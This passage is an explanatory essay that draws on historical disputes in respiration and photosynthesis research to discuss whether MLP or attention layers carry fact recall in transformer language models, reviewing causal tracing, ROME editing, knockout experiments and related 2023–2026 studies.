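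In 1937 Hans Krebs proposed instead that these acids are stages in a cycle, now called the citric acid cycle. Oxaloacetic acid combines with a fragment of food, the product breaks down step by step through succinic, fumaric and malic acid, and oxaloacetic acid forms again. A small amount of any of them can therefore support a lot of respiration. Malonic acid blocks the cycle just after succinic acid, but fumaric acid enters beyond the block, so it can supply oxaloacetic acid for one more turn.

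The amount of respiration that fumaric acid restored could distinguish the two explanations. As a hydrogen carrier, a molecule of fumaric acid could be used repeatedly, but in a blocked cycle each molecule should let the muscle burn only one molecule of pyruvic acid, which comes from sugar. In 1940 Krebs and Leonard Eggleston found roughly this one-to-one ratio in poisoned muscle.

### How many quanta photosynthesis needs

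Warburg spent decades on another dispute, and there the two sides could not both be partly right. The question was how many quanta of light a green cell must absorb to release one molecule of oxygen:

CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

In 1922 and 1923 Warburg and Negelein published measurements on the single-celled alga *Chlorella*. They used suspensions dense enough to absorb all the light, measured the gas exchange with a manometer, and found that about four quanta were enough to form one CH₂O unit, which is one-sixth of a sugar molecule. In later work with Dean Burk, Warburg put the number nearer three. Robert Emerson, who had taken his doctorate under Warburg in Berlin, got values between 8 and 12, as did several other American laboratories.

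The reaction stores about 470 kilojoules per mole of oxygen, and a mole of red quanta at 680 nanometres carries about 176 kilojoules, so energy conservation requires at least 2.7 quanta per molecule of oxygen. The cell would store nearly 90 per cent of the light energy it absorbed if it used three quanta, about two-thirds if it used four, and about one-third if it used eight. Warburg's figures therefore implied that photosynthesis is close to perfectly efficient.

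The measurement was difficult because algae use oxygen in respiration while they are producing it, so the experimenter has to correct for the oxygen they use. A manometer also responds to carbon dioxide. Emerson and Charlton Lewis found that *Chlorella* can give off a burst of carbon dioxide in the first minutes after the light comes on. Suppose cells absorb 80 quanta and release 10 molecules of oxygen, a requirement of eight quanta per molecule. If they also give off 10 molecules of carbon dioxide and the experimenter counts these as oxygen, the requirement appears to be four. Warburg often used short periods of light, in which such a burst makes up a large part of the reading.

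Warburg worked in Emerson's laboratory in Illinois in 1948, but the two did not agree on the quantum requirement, and Warburg never accepted the higher number. Aebi (1954), in *Der Energiehaushalt der Zellen*, the text of an inaugural lecture in Bern, still named Warburg as the person who had studied the quantum requirement most closely, and cited his papers from 1922 to 1953.

Emerson's later work pointed to the reason for it. In 1957 he reported that far-red light, which drives photosynthesis poorly, works much better when the cells also receive light of a shorter wavelength. Together they produce more oxygen than the sum of what each produces alone. The rule for a series explains this if photosynthesis has two light-driven steps. Suppose far-red light can drive 50 units through one step but only 10 through the other, so 10 get through. The shorter wavelength can drive 20 and 40, so 20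 get through. Together they can drive 70 and 50, so 50 get through, compared with a total of 30 when each is used alone.

In 1960 Robert Hill, who had purified cytochrome c with Keilin, and Fay Bendall proposed a scheme with two light reactions in series. Releasing one molecule of oxygen from water requires removing four electrons, and light has to push each electron twice, which takes eight quanta. Real cells lose some of the light they absorb, so measured requirements are usually somewhat higher.

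Emerson was right about the minimum number of light quanta needed to produce one oxygen molecule. He and Warburg gave values for the same quantity, so Emerson's eight and Warburg's four could not both be right, and a compromise of six would also have been wrong. Warburg's pressure readings may have been accurate, but if so, he measured something other than the steady production of oxygen. In respiration, by contrast, the iron enzyme and the dehydrogenases could both exist, and showing that one was necessary did not show that the other was unnecessary.

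### When to expect it

Two rival localizations are more likely to both be partly right if they name different components and conflict only because each side claims its component is the only one that matters. Restating both positions without that claim can show whether any disagreement remains.

The evidence also has to show what each component does when it is working. Damaging a component cannot show this by itself, for the reason Gregory gave with his radio. Warburg had the absorption spectrum of an enzyme that reacts with oxygen, and Thunberg had an enzyme that converts succinic acid into fumaric acid. Each result described a definite reaction that could be stated without mentioning the other side's enzyme.

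In a series, something must also pass from one component to the other. In respiration this was hydrogen, or its electrons, and researchers could intercept it with a dye. If nothing passes between the components, they may still be parallel routes. Both sides would then be partly right in a different way, because each component would account for a share of the total, and that share might vary with the organism or conditions. For example, Arum flower spikes and heart muscle divide their respiration between routes very differently.

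An earlier dispute about respiration warns against assuming that the answer must combine the rival views. In the 1870s Carl Ludwig's school in Leipzig held that much of the body's oxidation takes place in the blood, while Eduard Pflüger in Bonn placed it in the tissues. An animal cannot live long without blood, so evidence from damage favoured Ludwig too. In 1877 Ernst Oertmann, working in Pflüger's laboratory, replaced the blood of frogs with salt solution and kept them in pure oxygen. They took up about as much oxygen as normal frogs. Blood delivers the oxygen, but almost all the oxidation takes place in the tissues.

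## Fact recall in language models: the cases for MLP layers and for attention layers

Researchers also disagree about where fact recall happens in language models. Fact recall is completing a statement from what a model learned in training. For example, given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model such as GPT-2 continues with "Paris". It learned this fact through small adjustments to its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Early work traced fact recall mainly to one kind of component, the MLP layer. A 2025 comparison of 17 models traced it, in one family of models, to another kind, the attention layer.

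### How a transformer completes a sentence

Most language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). Many models would split "Eiffel" into several tokens, but it is simpler to treat "The Eiffel Tower is in" as five positions, one per word.

At each position the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that changes as the computation proceeds. In GPT-2 XL the list has 1,600 entries. At the start it depends only on the word and its place in the sentence, so the vector at "Tower" is the same for "The Eiffel Tower" as for "The Bloody Tower". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds two things to the vector at every position:

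hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer *l*, aₗ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and mₗ is what the MLP part adds. Researchers usually refer to the two parts as the attention layer and the MLP layer. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network.)

An attention layer moves information between positions. At "Tower", it compares the vector there with the vectors at "The", "Eiffel" and "Tower" itself, weights each by how well it matches, and adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the vector at "Tower". It cannot use the later words "is" and "in", because in these models each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that do this in parallel.

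An MLP layer processes each position separately, so its output at "Tower" depends only on the vector at "Tower". It multiplies each position's vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention layers are necessary because without them "Eiffel" could not affect the vector at "Tower", and nothing about the tower could reach the vector at "in". The dispute is about which weights supply "Paris" after the model has combined "Eiffel" with "Tower".

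### Keys and values in MLP layers

The case for MLP layers began with a way of reading their formula. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, yet few people had studied what they do. Leaving out a constant term, the output of an MLP layer is

output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

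where x is the incoming vector, f is the nonlinear function, kᵢ is row *i* of the first matrix and vᵢ is row *i* of the second. If x points in much the same direction as kᵢ, the product x · kᵢ is large and the layer adds a lot of vᵢ. The rows of the first matrix thus work like keys, and the rows of the second like values stored under them. A key that responds to "Eiffel Tower" could have a value that makes "Paris" more probable.

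Geva and colleagues tested whether real keys respond to recognizable patterns in text. They picked ten keys at random from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, then collected the 25 text fragments from the training data that activated each key most. Graduate students found a repeated pattern for all 160 keys. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television programmes.

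The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the word after the text fragment that most strongly activated the key. The two words almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but in the upper layers they matched in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance.

Keys and values are clearly related, but their top words did not match for the great majority of pairs. A layer also blends hundreds of values at a time, and in at least 68 per cent of examples its top word was not the top word of any single value. Most of the patterns were phrases and topics, not facts about particular things, and the experiments did not test whether a model's answers depend on those patterns.

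### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this dependence by interfering with the model while it ran. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally. The researchers record every vector and every layer's output, along with the probability of "Paris".
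2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one item recorded in the clean run, such as the vector at "Tower" after layer 15. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The indirect effect of the restored item is the probability it brings back:

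IE = P(Paris, with noise and the item restored) − P(Paris, with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from about 27 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring activations at the last word of the subject, "Tower" in the example, recovered much of the loss.

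| Restored at the subject's last word | Indirect effect (points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector after layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 1.6 | 9% |

At the last word of the sentence, "in", attention mattered much more. Restoring attention outputs around layer 32 raised the average probability by about 8 percentage points, to 16.5 per cent.

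In a second intervention, called severing, Meng and colleagues restored the vector at the subject's last word but froze the later MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring a vector from one of the lowest layers then no longer helped, while for vectors from higher layers the freezing made little difference. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. The answer therefore seems to depend on something the MLP layers do to the vector at "Tower" partway up the stack.

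Based on these results, they proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject to it, and that higher attention layers then copy the result to the end of the sentence. They conjectured that a model could store any given fact equally well in any of these MLP layers.

The table gives only a coarse location. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten at once. A recorded MLP output also reflects everything the model computed before it, including what earlier attention layers gathered. Restoring it shows that the output contains the information needed for the answer, but that information may have come from elsewhere. Severing is better evidence on this point, because the model starts from a clean vector and fails only when the MLP layers can't process it.

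There were exceptions. When the subject was "Windows Media Player", the decisive word was "Windows", not "Player". In two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, early attention layers at the subject's last word mattered visibly more than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues allowed that attention weights might play a larger role in storing facts in these models. Alternatively, the two models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, so they may have to gather the words of a name within a layer or two.

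### Rewriting a fact

If an MLP layer stores facts as values under keys, a researcher should be able to replace a fact. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to try this. ROME treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns the value Wk for a key k.

Suppose the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The key k\* is the layer's internal activity at "Tower", averaged over texts with different random openings. The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model complete the sentence with "Rome" while changing its completions of "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible. The researchers find v\* by numerical search, and then change the matrix once:

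W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs existing memories as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + v\* − Wk\*, which is v\*, as intended. If another key k satisfies uᵀk = 0, the added term is zero and the layer returns the same value as before.

They tested the method on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model rated the false answer above the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also made the model prefer the false answers, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

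Edits worked best at the subject's last word and in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. This agreement between two different experiments was the most persuasive part of the MLP case. But a layer that can be edited to hold a fact may not have stored the original one, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that tracing poorly predicts which layer is best to edit.

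### Qwen and the early attention layers

Most of this evidence came from GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the tests to 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion weights: five GPT models, three of Meta's LLaMA models, five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models built on LLaMA or Qwen. They used 100 facts that the models completed correctly and concentrated on the last word of the subject.

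The first experiments used restoration, as in causal tracing. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP layers had the largest effects. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, the early attention layers stood out, though the early MLP layers also contributed.

Their knockout experiment supported the same conclusion. They zeroed the output of either the attention layers or the MLP layers at the subject's last word, across five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" and "iron" would presumably both count. The share of such tokens dropped sharply when they removed early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and when they removed early attention layers in most Qwen models.

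The model families did not divide clearly between reliance on MLP layers and reliance on attention layers. In GPT-2 Large, early attention as well as MLP layers had a strong effect in restoration tests. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, knockout tests suggested that recall depended on attention, although restoration tests had shown no clear attention effect. The 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model built on Qwen depended on both kinds of layer, and the results for the 7-billion-weight version were inconsistent.

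### Severing points the other way

Severing gave a different result for Qwen. Choe and colleagues first measured how unevenly the restoration effects were spread over the layers, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every layer contributes equally and about 0.96 if one layer out of 28 has the whole effect. In Qwen and the DeepSeek models built on it, the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer. They then severed the most concentrated attention layer and, separately, the most concentrated MLP layer, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

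| Model | Drop after severing attention | Drop after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter far more than attention layers in all four models. Attention layers matter least in the two models where they score higher than MLP layers on the other measures.

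Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the many routes information can take through attention. If one is cut, another may still deliver the information. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, and severing it interrupts the flow directly. On this view, severing understates what attention does, and knockout is more reliable because it blocks the output completely.

The figures for LLaMA-3.2-1B are a problem for this explanation. Severing its attention has about as small an effect as in Qwen, but Choe and colleagues class LLaMA as a model that recalls facts in its MLP layers. If alternative paths hide the role of attention in Qwen, they could hide it in LLaMA too. Severing attention has the largest effect in GPT-2 XL, which is also classed as an MLP model. The severing results therefore do not support a difference between the families, even if the explanation is right.

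Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found alternative paths for most of the facts they tested in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each model. For each fact, they searched for a small set of layers sufficient to process the subject. They let the subject's vector pass through those layers only, and gave the skipped layers vectors from a different subject, for instance Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. They then searched again, allowing deeper layers, and found a second sufficient set for 80.1 per cent of facts in LLaMA and 82.7 per cent in Qwen.

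So cutting one layer can easily miss something important. But Hochman and colleagues treated each layer as a whole, attention and MLP together, and found redundancy about equally common in both models. This does not fit the idea that alternative paths protect attention in particular. It is also unclear whether the models use the second set when nobody interferes with them.

A simpler possibility is that attention in Qwen matters mainly in the first few layers. Severing starts from a restored clean vector, which already contains whatever the earlier attention layers gathered, so cutting attention after those first layers should have little effect even if the early attention was essential.

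### What a knockout removes

The knockout results also have more than one interpretation. Setting attention to zero at "Tower" in the first five layers keeps information about "Eiffel" out of that token's vector while the MLP layers there process it. Those MLP layers would then receive only a representation of a generic tower, so recall would suffer even if the fact were in their weights.

Choe and colleagues assembled 100 facts whose subjects consist of a single token, so there were no earlier parts of a name to collect. Restoring early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT models, which suggests that Qwen's early attention does more than assemble names. However, the test compared attention in the two groups of models and did not compare Qwen's attention with its own MLP layers. It also used restoration rather than knockouts, so it does not rule out the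 simpler reading of the knockout results.

Removing attention heads may damage more than fact recall. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads from Qwen2.5 models and tested them on 493 simple facts. Removing all the heads in the first layer reduced accuracy by 97 per cent in the model with 1.5 billion weights and by 93 per cent in the one with 7 billion. But the most important head for an unrelated task, naming which of two people in a text receives something from the other, was in the same layer. Removing that head alone reduced the 7-billion model's preference for the right name by 90 per cent and made the smaller model prefer the wrong one. Almost any task in these models may need the first attention layer.

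Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, disabled the layers, heads and neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active in recall than in reasoning. Recall fell by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2 per cent. The test had only 60 questions and did not separate attention from MLP layers. Still, a 15 per cent loss is so much smaller than a 93 per cent loss that there is reason to suspect that knocking out early attention damages much more than fact recall.

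Nobody has explained why Qwen differs. Venkatesh suggests the cause is grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share some of their weights. Qwen has it and the GPT-2 models don't, but the LLaMA models also have it, and Choe and colleagues mostly found that early MLP layers dominate in those models. They also compared the width of the MLP layers, the number of heads and the size of the vocabulary, but none of these matched the pattern. The number of layers doesn't explain it either, since small GPT-2 models with 12 or 24 layers showed no clear attention effect.

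### Replications and newer models

The closest replication supports a weaker version of the attention result. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, restoring ten layers at a time as Meng and colleagues had done. To compare models, they divided the recovered probability by the probability that the noise had removed:

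recovery = 100 × (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

In both models, the main early site was the MLP layers at the subject's last word. Early attention layers also had a secondary effect in Qwen.

Park and Jo found the same secondary effect in Dream, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in stages instead of writing from left to right. Dream's developers started its training from Qwen2.5's weights, so it probably inherited the effect. In Dream and another diffusion model, knocking out ten MLP layers at a time ranked the layers almost the same as tracing did. Park and Jo's work contradicts the strong reading of the restoration results, but they did not test the attention knockouts.

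They also edited four MLP layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and the model gave the new answer for all 500 facts they tried. Choe and colleagues had advised people editing Qwen to target its attention layers more than its MLP layers. Editing the MLP layers evidently works well enough, but for the reason given earlier, this does not show where Qwen kept the original facts.

Other recent work also focuses on the MLP layers. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited the MLP weights in layers 3 to 10 of Google's Gemma-2-2B to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, then compared the model's internal features before and after. A feature that promotes "Italy" became active at the subject's position, and others associated with Roman history appeared elsewhere. These changes show how an edited fact spreads through a model, but they are not independent evidence of where facts are stored, because the researchers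 chose which layers to edit. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), removing consecutive MLP layers affected factual words more, and more selectively, than removing attention layers.

Some recent models replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to two such models. In a Qwen3 model, restoring one expert in layer 44 helped more than restoring a comparable expert. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out, but restoring all the experts handling the token together reproduced the layer's effect. These experiments narrow down where the MLP layers matter in a newer Qwen model, but they don't compare experts with attention.

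Other results point to a larger role for attention layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that early MLP layers and early attention layers at the subject's words both mattered in every language model tested. *ACE* (2025) reports that recall in Qwen3-8B begins in the shallower attention layers and finishes in deeper MLP layers.

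## Whether MLP and attention layers are successive steps in fact recall

Most of the experiments on Qwen and GPT models compared how much MLP and attention layers mattered at one position, the last word of the subject. That comparison, like the question Warburg and Wieland argued over, leaves out the possibility that the two do different jobs in turn. A model could recall facts in one kind of layer alone, in both kinds in series, or in both in parallel. In the GPT models, the evidence favours a series for the part of recall that concerns the subject.

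### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly completed statements per model. They first set chosen attention weights in a layer to zero, which stops information from passing between two positions in that layer. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer can get through in the next.

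Blocking information from the subject's words to the last word ("in") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. The probability fell by 35 to 45 per cent when information from the other words was blocked in lower layers. Information about the question therefore reaches the last word before information about the subject does.

They then counted how many of the 50 top-ranked words for the vector at the subject's last word occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, a test that Choe and colleagues later adapted. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of such words rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the average of the subject's starting vectors. Zeroing what ten consecutive early MLP layers added at this position cut the share by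 about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent.

The vector at "Tower" cannot depend on the later words "is in", so the MLP layers must add many properties of the tower to it, and a later step must select the relevant one. Geva and colleagues found that attention usually does this. For 68.2 per cent of the statements, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's final answer as its top-ranked word. The figure for MLP layers was 31.3 per cent. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among some 50,000 words, so the attention layers were not simply copying that vector's top-ranked word.

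Another experiment tested whether the later step depends on the earlier one. The researchers gave the upper attention layers the subject's vectors from lower layers, before the MLP layers had added much. The share of statements in which attention produced the answer fell by up to half. This is better evidence that the steps are successive than the two knockouts, which measured different things. The MLP knockout counted words related to the subject, not correct answers.

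Of the three arrangements, this one most resembles the respiratory chain. The early MLP layers correspond to the dehydrogenases, the vector at "Tower" to the cytochromes, and the upper attention layers to the oxidase. Cutting the last word off from "Tower" is the counterpart of adding cyanide. Because information only passes forwards, the vector at "Tower" keeps the properties it encodes even though the model fails to answer correctly, much as cytochrome in poisoned yeast keeps its electrons.

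The closest thing to a bypass experiment comes from models that answer questions about pictures. *Too Late to Recall* compares 14 of them with the text-only models they were built on or with their own answers to text prompts. Eleven recalled fewer facts about something shown in a picture than about the same thing named in text, even when they had identified it correctly. In three models of the LLaVA family, the identity of the pictured object became clear only in the middle to late layers, too late for the early MLP layers to use it.

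The researchers recorded the text-only model's MLP outputs for the written name and inserted them into the early layers of the picture model. On questions that only the text model had answered correctly, this recovered 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when the same outputs were inserted at random positions. Later layers can evidently use the output of a step that their own model did not perform. As in causal tracing, though, the recorded MLP outputs also reflect earlier attention.

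Some attention heads might supply facts themselves, which wouldn't fit a simple series of MLP and attention steps. Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject's words to the answer in 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3 per cent of such cases in GPT-J. These estimates are rough because the researchers applied the heads to the words' starting vectors instead of the vectors the heads normally receive.

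Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's finished vector is often not enough for a model to give the right answer. They took the vector from the point where it needed no further processing, supplied it to all later layers, and replaced all earlier activity with activity from a different subject. LLaMA 3.1 8B still gave the right answer for about 56 per cent of the statements and Qwen3 8B for about 44 per cent. In the other cases, later words must also have drawn on earlier versions of the vector.

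### Contributions that add up

Layers only add to a model's vectors, and the step that turns the last vector into scores for possible next words is nearly linear, so researchers can estimate how much each component adds to each word's score. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) did this in *Summing Up the Facts* for a small, hand-written set of facts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They also split each attention head's contribution by the word it came from.

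Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read mostly from the subject and raise the scores of its properties, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mostly from "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is. A third group does both. MLP layers at the last word also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one. "Italy" gets a contribution from every group, so it gets the highest total score.

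The subject heads affect the output even when what they add doesn't help complete the prompt. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit for "basketball".

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components independently raise the right answer's score, the components differ in kind, and their sum favours the right answer even when a single component would not. Their example is a model that judges whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always gets 1.5.

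| Number | Score from 2 | Score from 3 | Total for "true" | Score for "false" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | true |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | false |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | false |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | false |

Disabling either circuit makes the model wrong about 6. Two steps in series would give the same verdicts, although neither circuit here receives anything from the other. A researcher has to check the surviving component's output to tell the two arrangements apart, because blocking the first step in a series changes the output of the second, while blocking one part of a sum leaves the other part's output unchanged.

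By that standard, recall in Pythia is partly a series of steps and partly a sum of separate contributions. The subject heads read a vector that earlier layers have enriched, so they depend on the MLP layers. The relation heads hardly depend on the subject. Replacing the activity of the strongest relation heads with activity from another run did not reduce performance on average. The model then adds the two kinds of contribution at the last word. Relation heads differ from an alternative oxidase, which is a complete route to oxygen, because no relation head could choose Italy by itself.

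The division may be less clean in other models and for other types of fact. Chughtai and colleagues had preliminary results suggesting that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how concentrated a relation's features are in single attention heads depends on how specific the relation is, judged by its range of possible answers.

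### One task, two networks

Whether a model must recall facts in a particular kind of layer is partly a mathematical question. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) addressed it in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* by designing two one-layer networks for the same task. Each of N subjects has one randomly assigned answer for each of R relations, and the network must produce the right answer when given a subject and a relation.

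Both designs give each possible answer a code, a list of +1s and −1s. With 4,096 subjects, 72 entries are enough to keep the answers distinct. A subject's starting vector is its R answer codes stacked one above another.

In one network, attention does nothing selective. It weights the two tokens equally, and the result is a vector that holds all R answers of the subject together with the number *j* of the relation. The MLP then computes, for each entry *v* in block *l*,

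max(v − f, 0) − max(−v − f, 0), where f = 2 · |l − j|

In the block that matches the relation, f is 0 and the formula returns *v*. In every other block f is at least 2, which is more than *v* can be, so both terms are 0 and only the right answer is left.

The other network has no MLP, only R attention heads, one per relation. If the relation in the question matches a head's relation, the head attends to the subject and copies the one block assigned to that head. Otherwise it attends to the relation token, which has only zeros in that block. Adding up the heads' outputs gives the right answer.

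The selection step is in the MLP of one network and in the attention heads of the other, so the task alone does not determine where a model recalls a fact. In both networks, the facts themselves are in the subjects' starting vectors, which a comparison of MLP with attention layers would miss.

Training can produce such a solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer networks with an MLP on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Networks that could adjust their starting vectors learned all the facts with vectors of 128 entries. When the starting vectors were frozen at random values, the networks needed 512 entries to learn 16 relations, because they had to store the facts in their other weights.

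The researchers then froze a trained network, invented new facts and changed only the subjects' vectors to match them. The MLP answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts without further training, which it could not have done by storing the old facts.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes the reverse experiment. The researchers trained a small transformer on a recall task and then replaced its MLP with one that stored different facts. The transformer's answers matched the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers had designed the network to make this possible, for instance by keeping some of the attention weights fixed during training. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of swap to edit a transformer's facts. So for similar tasks, a network can store the facts in the starting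 vectors or in the MLP, depending on how it was built and trained.

Real models are deeper, their facts are not random, and most names take up several tokens. In five such models, including two Qwen and two LLaMA models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear map could often recover the answer from the subject's vector. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the starting vectors and 0.69 at the best later layer, where 1 would mean that the right word always ranks first. We would expect this increase if successive layers add properties, but it does not show which kind of layer added them.

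Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that the two accounts are compatible, since early and middle layers could look facts up and later layers could select from the result. Their measurements suggest that some facts are much easier to read from the subject's vector than others. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map reproduced the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of capital cities but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. They could partly predict such differences from what the model associated with a subject before any question was asked. An account of successive steps in which later layers simply read off a property may therefore fit capitals better than fathers.

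### Where tracing points and where edits work

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to edit a fact in a model is where it is stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly, they measured the causal tracing effect at each MLP layer. They then used ROME to rewrite every fact at several layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer.

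Tracing barely predicted how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits in layers 4 to 9 changed many facts that tracing had located in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

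Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than about 3 further percentage points of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

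They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Hochman and colleagues instead propose that recalling a fact takes several transformations of the subject's vector, so an edit can succeed at any stage the model needs, wherever the fact is stored. As with methylene blue in poisoned muscle, an intervention can work without acting on the natural component.

The result does not show that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing is used to find activity that carries information about the answer, while editing tests which weights can change the answer. The experiment edited only MLP layers, so it does not test whether attention layers store facts.

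### Where the comparison with respiration fails

Electrons are conserved, so every pair that leaves succinic acid must end up on a carrier or on oxygen. Biochemists could therefore compare what the food gave up with what the oxygen received. Transformers copy information instead of moving it. When an attention head reads the vector at "Tower", the vector does not change and other heads can read the same property from it, so researchers have no single quantity to track. Transformers also have no counterpart to the rule that the slowest step in a series limits the flow.

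The carriers in the respiratory chain also react in a fixed order. In a transformer, layer 30 can use what layer 5 added to the shared vector even if no layer in between uses it, which makes alternative routes easy to form. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed one component and others partly compensated for it. The alternative oxidase plays a similar role in a poisoned plant, but it is one known enzyme, whereas a large model may have many substitutes.

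An enzyme also has a more definite role than an MLP or attention layer. Attention appears at both ends of the proposed series, because early heads gather the words of a name and later heads extract a property. The early attention effect that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen may therefore be part of the series rather than an alternative to it. One attention layer can serve many unrelated tasks, whereas Thunberg's succinate enzyme was highly selective.

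Different models may also recall facts differently. Respiration also varies between cells, as the arum shows, but animal mitochondria share an ancestor and have very similar respiratory chains. The GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families share a general design, but separate companies trained them on different data. Since a task can have several solutions, a result from one family is only weak evidence about another.

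### Experiments that could decide

Models are easier to experiment on than muscle in one respect, because a researcher can record every activation and remove exactly one component's output. A poison used on muscle may affect more than its intended target.

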